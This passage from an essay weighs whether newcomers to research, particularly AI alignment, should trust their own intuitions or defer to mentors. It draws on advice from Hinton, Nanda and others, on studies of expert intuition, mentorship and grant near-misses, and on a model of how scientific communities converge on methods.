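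In this comparison, a mentor supplies labels, the right answers attached to training examples. A student can ask whether an idea is good instead of spending six months finding out that it was poor. Nanda advises students to predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking. If the answer surprises them, they should find out what the mentor knew that they didn't, and restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary.

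Writing down a prediction first partly answers Kulveit's worry about losing a good question, because it requires the student to form an opinion. The student can then follow the mentor's advice, keep a record of where they disagreed, and check months later who was right. But a student who becomes very good at predicting a mentor may also have learned the mentor's mistakes.

Hinton has a similar analogy that makes this seem less dangerous. He told Sana about training a network to recognise handwritten digits with half the labels deliberately wrong. He kept each wrong label fixed, so the network never saw those images with the correct answer, but it still got its error rate down to 5% or less. This was the basis for his remark about smart students who ignore half of what their advisor says.

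The experiment probably worked because the wrong labels were scattered. If they were spread evenly over the other nine digits, half of the images of a 7 would still be labeled 7, and only about 6% would have each wrong label. But if most of the 7s were labeled 1, the network would learn to call them 1s. Mentors' mistakes can also be scattered or shared. A student can get past one advisor's odd opinions by talking to several people, but that won't correct a mistake that everyone in the field shares, such as the old belief about local optima.

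The network also had thousands of examples, while a newcomer might get a few dozen serious judgements from a mentor in a year. And the network could identify the wrong labels only by training on all of them. A student who rejects half of an advisor's opinions in the first month has little basis for choosing which ones to reject.

When Sana's interviewer asked how people can develop better intuitions, Hinton replied that believing everything you are told is "fatal". He recommended having a strong view of the world and rejecting what doesn't fit it, because people who try to accommodate everything end up with a view too vague to rule anything out. He admitted that this can go badly wrong, as it did with his belief in Boltzmann machines.

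When a mentor says something that doesn't fit your view of the field, Hinton would often reject it, while Nanda would ask why. Hinton's habit works well for someone whose view is already mostly right. Newcomers seldom have such a view, and an answer that doesn't fit theirs is often the most useful thing a mentor can offer them. They can ask why without accepting the answer, so asking needn't lead to the vagueness Hinton warns about.

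Nanda thinks conviction keeps people going through setbacks, and that it's fine for newcomers to be overconfident at first if it gets them to do more research and they pay attention to the results. But he warns that people usually feel conviction long before their intuitions are accurate. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps them a lot.

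### Is senior researchers' taste reliable in alignment?

All this assumes that senior researchers have good taste. Kulveit doubted that this holds equally in every field. He thought AI governance, as Shevlane's colleagues practised it, divided fairly well into smaller problems that senior people could hand to juniors. That works less well in a field that hasn't settled on its methods or may need to replace them. Shah thought Shevlane's advice also applied to technical AI safety, at least.

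Nanda's account partly supports Kulveit. If taste comes from feedback, senior alignment researchers should be good at judging whether an experiment is sound or a result is likely to hold up, because they have had plenty of feedback on such questions. They have had much less on whether a whole line of research will make far more capable future systems safe. Shah made a related point when he said that you can't just run experiments on AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He formed his overall view by shutting himself in his room for months to read and think, and by talking to other junior students. He learned how to do research from practice and from his advisors.

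That suggests deferring more on how to do the work than on which broad approach to believe in. But uncertainty about the broad approach doesn't make a newcomer's view of it better. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo warns junior researchers against planning to do purely conceptual work. He thinks they should assume it is useless until it leads to code or proofs, which they will have to produce themselves. Senior researchers with hands-on experience may be able to think mainly at a high level, he says, but junior researchers can't plan on that.

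Seniority in another field is also a weak reason to defer. Nanda says research taste often transfers poorly between fields, and a psychology professor suggested in an online discussion that established academics bring their own bad ideas about alignment, which vary by field.

The organisers of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, listed as a possible harm of the programme that participants might defer to mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. A reader objected that the field was at least as likely to suffer from too little deference. The reader argued that inexperienced people who learn mainly from each other spread naive views, and that the field needs more mentors who are willing to teach and don't think deference is bad.

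The organisers replied that they worried about both problems. If nobody learns what the experts know, the field fills with confident beginners who repeat basic mistakes. So MATS selects people who can absorb a mentor's way of thinking, and has generally not accepted anyone without a mentor. But if everyone adopts their mentor's views, the field doesn't move beyond its existing approaches. To prevent that, MATS has participants examine their assumptions and debate with their peers.

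The reader saw peers as a source of bad ideas, while the organisers saw them as a check on mentors. Both could be right, depending on whether the peers have already learned enough to argue about something specific. Shah's conversations with fellow students seem to have worked well, but he and the other students were all reading the existing work at the time.

In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* with Ng, Hinton advised new graduate students to look for an advisor whose beliefs are similar to their own, which reduces the downside of deferring. An advisor who cares deeply about a student's topic will give it a lot of time and good advice, he said, while one who isn't interested will give much less useful advice. Hinton's own PhD advisor wasn't interested in his topic.

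A student who follows this advice uses their own intuition to choose the general direction and can then defer to the advisor on much of the daily work. This would protect the kind of question Kulveit worries about, since the advisor already thinks the question is worth asking. But an advisor who shares a student's beliefs will probably share their blind spots too, so the student also needs to hear from people who think the whole approach is wrong.

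It also requires finding such an advisor who has room for another student. Hinton could not find one in Britain once Longuet-Higgins had lost interest in neural networks, and Ngo says alignment is short of mentors. He suggests that the best mentor may work outside alignment, as long as they would be excited to supervise a relevant project. Newcomers who can't find anyone are in Bob's position after his five minutes with Alice. They can let experts suggest what to think about, but they will probably do better work on a problem they understand.

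## What do studies show about judgement, mentors and persistence?

It would be hard to randomly assign newcomers to trust their intuitions or defer to others, then compare their careers a decade or two later. But researchers have studied several parts of the dispute separately, and their results are better evidence than anecdotes and personal estimates.

### When can you trust an intuition?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

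They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation matches cases the person has seen before. This requires an environment regular enough that some signs reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in newborn intensive care have both, and some can spot a dangerous infection before it shows up in blood tests. People who forecast politics many years ahead have neither, and in one long-running study, experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

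Designing an experiment comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. The same faults, such as a missing comparison or a bug in the data, recur across projects, and, as Nanda points out, the feedback is quick. Choosing an alignment agenda, a broad line of work for making AI safe, meets neither condition. The systems that matter most don't exist yet, and the methods for building them keep changing. Feedback may take many years, and even if things go well, it may be unclear whether the agenda was the reason. Choosing a project within an agenda falls in between, because the feedback is slow but usually comes.

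Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Experts have trouble seeing where their skill ends, because an unskilled intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people who succeed by chance tend to become overconfident, which is a reason for caution about anyone whose reputation rests on one big success.

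Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if senior people in a research field steer everyone away from an idea, the work that might make it succeed could go undone, and the lack of results would seem to prove them right.

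None of this helps a newcomer who wants to trust their own intuitions. Kahneman and Klein accept that talent matters, but argue that a correct intuition is just luck if the person has had no chance to learn. Most of their examples come from fields such as medicine, chess and finance, so the same may not be true of research.

### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could tell which of two competing AI research ideas had scored better on a set of standard tests. The pairs came from conference papers, and one example is two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. They recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and similar systems, and gave each a topic they knew. About two-thirds had published on their topic. Five experts judged each pair, spending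 about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would get.

The best expert on each topic did better, and together these five people scored 60%. But Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing the scores, which rewards luck. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of them will get nearly 70% right on average. The experts also didn't agree much. They sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people flipping coins. So a newcomer who asked two of these experts which idea would win might have got opposite answers.

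The test had only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. It was also difficult, because both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a published paper. Shevlane wants mentors to pick the best few of a newcomer's ten ideas, most of which are bad, which may be much easier. The experts also didn't have to judge whether a question was worth asking or whether somebody had already answered it.

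The outcomes were partly predictable, though. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right, and 64.4% of the 45 that the experts had judged. Without this training it did no better than chance. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs. A small model trained for the task got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training for it.

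So there are patterns in which ideas work, but the experts hadn't learned them. Kahneman and Klein would explain this by saying that people often miss weak clues or use them inconsistently, while a statistical method applies them the same way every time. People also can't get nearly as much practice. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on some unpublished ideas, which had taken researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out. At that rate, someone working full time would test about 20 ideas a year.

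*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a related experiment that used records of more than 2,600 real AI experiments in nine settings. Lessons from earlier experiments made language models better at predicting the results of new ones in the same setting, and could help more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer. People may not learn the same way, but the result fits Shah's view of hands-on experience.

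Asking more experts doesn't always help either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners guessed the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of a product to see which does better. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Their answers overlapped so much that, statistically, the 15 people counted as fewer than two independent opinions. Predicting product tests is different from judging research, but a newcomer who consults five people from the same lab could also get overlapping answers.

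These results partly support Hinton's advice. If experts can't tell which of two reasonable methods will work, a newcomer shouldn't drop an idea just because a mentor predicts it will fail. But the newcomer has no reason to trust their own prediction either, and they will usually learn more from a quick experiment than from either opinion. Deferring to a mentor makes more sense on questions these experts didn't face, such as whether an idea is new, an experiment is sound, or anybody would care about the result.

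### Do mentors help, and should you follow their topics?

The effect of mentors is hard to study because talented students tend to go to talented mentors, and might have done well with anyone. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, reduced this problem using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who were similar on 11 measures, such as citations and number of students, but differed in whether they later won a scientific prize. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize, and so could not have chosen their mentor because of it.

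Students of the future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win a prize themselves, and about twice as likely after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences. But for roughly the first ten years after graduation, the other mentors' students were cited more, averaging 37 citations a year compared with 28. A newcomer who compared two labs by their recent graduates' records could easily have picked the one whose students were less likely to win prizes.

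Ma and colleagues compared one kind of mentor with another, so their results can't show how people do without a mentor. The matching may also have missed differences between the students. For example, future prizewinners might have attracted students who were more interested in ambitious problems.

Students were more successful when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This result fits Shah's policy of deferring for about three years at least as well as it fits Hinton's advice, because Ma and colleagues measured the share of joint papers across a student's whole body of work, not just the PhD. Someone who spends three years on a mentor's topic and the next thirty on something else would also have a small share. Ability might also explain the result, if the ablest students are more likely to work independently.

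Ma and colleagues suspect that students learn skills from a good mentor that are hard to write down, including how to choose problems, frame questions and respond to reviewers. These skills would still be useful after a student changed topic. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, a business school's research magazine, that it is up to the student to use this knowledge to break new ground. Students also did better when their mentor had fewer students, as you would expect if the mentor's time matters.

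A researcher's later mentor may matter more than the first. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both in graduate school and in a postdoc, a temporary research post that follows a PhD. They found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to later success than graduate mentors did.

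Great researchers don't necessarily give great advice. In the experiments behind *Tips From the Top*, which involved 8,693 people, the best players of a game gave new players more advice than others did, but the advice was no better, even though the new players thought it was. The tasks were short, and the British Psychological Society points out that people might have benefited from the extra advice with more time to use it.

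### Does it pay to persist after a rejection?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards research grants called R01s, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, largely on the basis of reviewers' scores. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who had narrowly missed a grant with 561 who had narrowly won one. The two groups had looked similar beforehand on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, so it was largely luck who won.

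Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But the scientists who had narrowly missed wrote more hits, papers among the 5% most cited in their field that year. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners, even though the winners had received about $290,000 more per person from the NIH.

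However, more of the scientists with near misses had left. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. This complicates the comparison because dropouts can raise a group's average without anyone improving. Suppose half of a group of 100 scientists write hits 20% of the time and the other half 10%, for an average of 15%. If 12 of the weaker half leave, the average for the remaining 88 rises to 15.7%.

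To check whether this explained the result, Wang and colleagues made the dropout rates equal by removing people from the winning group who had written many papers but few hits. This artificially boosted the winners, but the near-miss group still did better. A second method, designed to isolate the effect of falling just below the line, also favoured the near-miss group, although the result was only just statistically significant. So the scientists who persisted probably did improve.

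This supports Hinton less than it seems to, because these scientists persisted with their careers, but not necessarily with the ideas that reviewers had rejected. Wang and colleagues looked for changes of direction and found only a slight tendency for the near-miss group to publish more in fashionable areas, which is not what Hinton recommends. The rejections were also mild, since reviewers thought the proposals were almost good enough to fund. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell how far the result applies to worse setbacks. The applicants also had years of training, so they were not newcomers.

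Even with more dropouts, the near-miss group as a whole probably wrote about as many hit papers as the winners, with less money. Medical research therefore lost little, although some of the scientists didn't get to continue in the career they had trained for.

### Can stubbornness help a field but hurt the researcher?

Philosophers of science have studied a similar conflict with a computer model, in which choosing a research method is like choosing between two slot machines. It works like this:

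1. There are two methods, and one is slightly better. In one version it succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, but the scientists don't know this.
2. Each scientist starts with a random estimate of how often each method works.
3. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method they think is better.
4. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their estimates.
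5. After 10,000 rounds, the group has succeeded if everyone is using the better method.

Groups succeeded more often when the scientists formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw everyone else's. When everyone shares everything, an unlucky early result for the better method can lead the whole group to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, the unlucky result spreads slowly, so some scientists keep using the better method.

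Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well. The theory took about 30 years to recover, and in 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

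Stubbornness can also protect a group from this mistake. In the model, a scientist's starting estimate works like a memory of earlier attempts. An open-minded scientist might start as if they had seen the method succeed in two of four attempts, and a stubborn one as if they had seen it succeed in 3,500 of 7,000. Both think the method works 50% of the time. If it then succeeds in only 470 of 1,000 attempts, the open-minded scientist's estimate falls to 47% and the stubborn one's only to 49.6%, so the stubborn scientist is much more likely to carry on with it.

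When all the scientists in the model were very stubborn, the groups that shared all their results did best. Stubborn scientists who saw few of each other's results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. This is a problem for Hinton's advice, because he tells people both to keep going and to read little.

The model simplifies science by assuming that scientists never try a method they think is worse just to learn about it, that success rates never change, and that everyone reports their results honestly. The benefit of the ring also depends on how close the two methods are, and other philosophers have argued that cutting communication is bad advice for real scientists. The more general idea has wider support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of helping groups, including stubborn members and sparse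 networks, often work because the group keeps considering several solutions for a while before agreeing on one.

The model also leaves out the risks to a scientist's career. A scientist in the model who sticks with the worse method has slightly fewer successes, and everybody connected to them learns from the results. Real researchers can suffer much more for persisting, even when they are right. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published or persuade the Greek authorities to accept the treatment, and they eventually fined him for continuing. His persistence may have helped his patients, but it did little for the field because hardly anyone saw his results.
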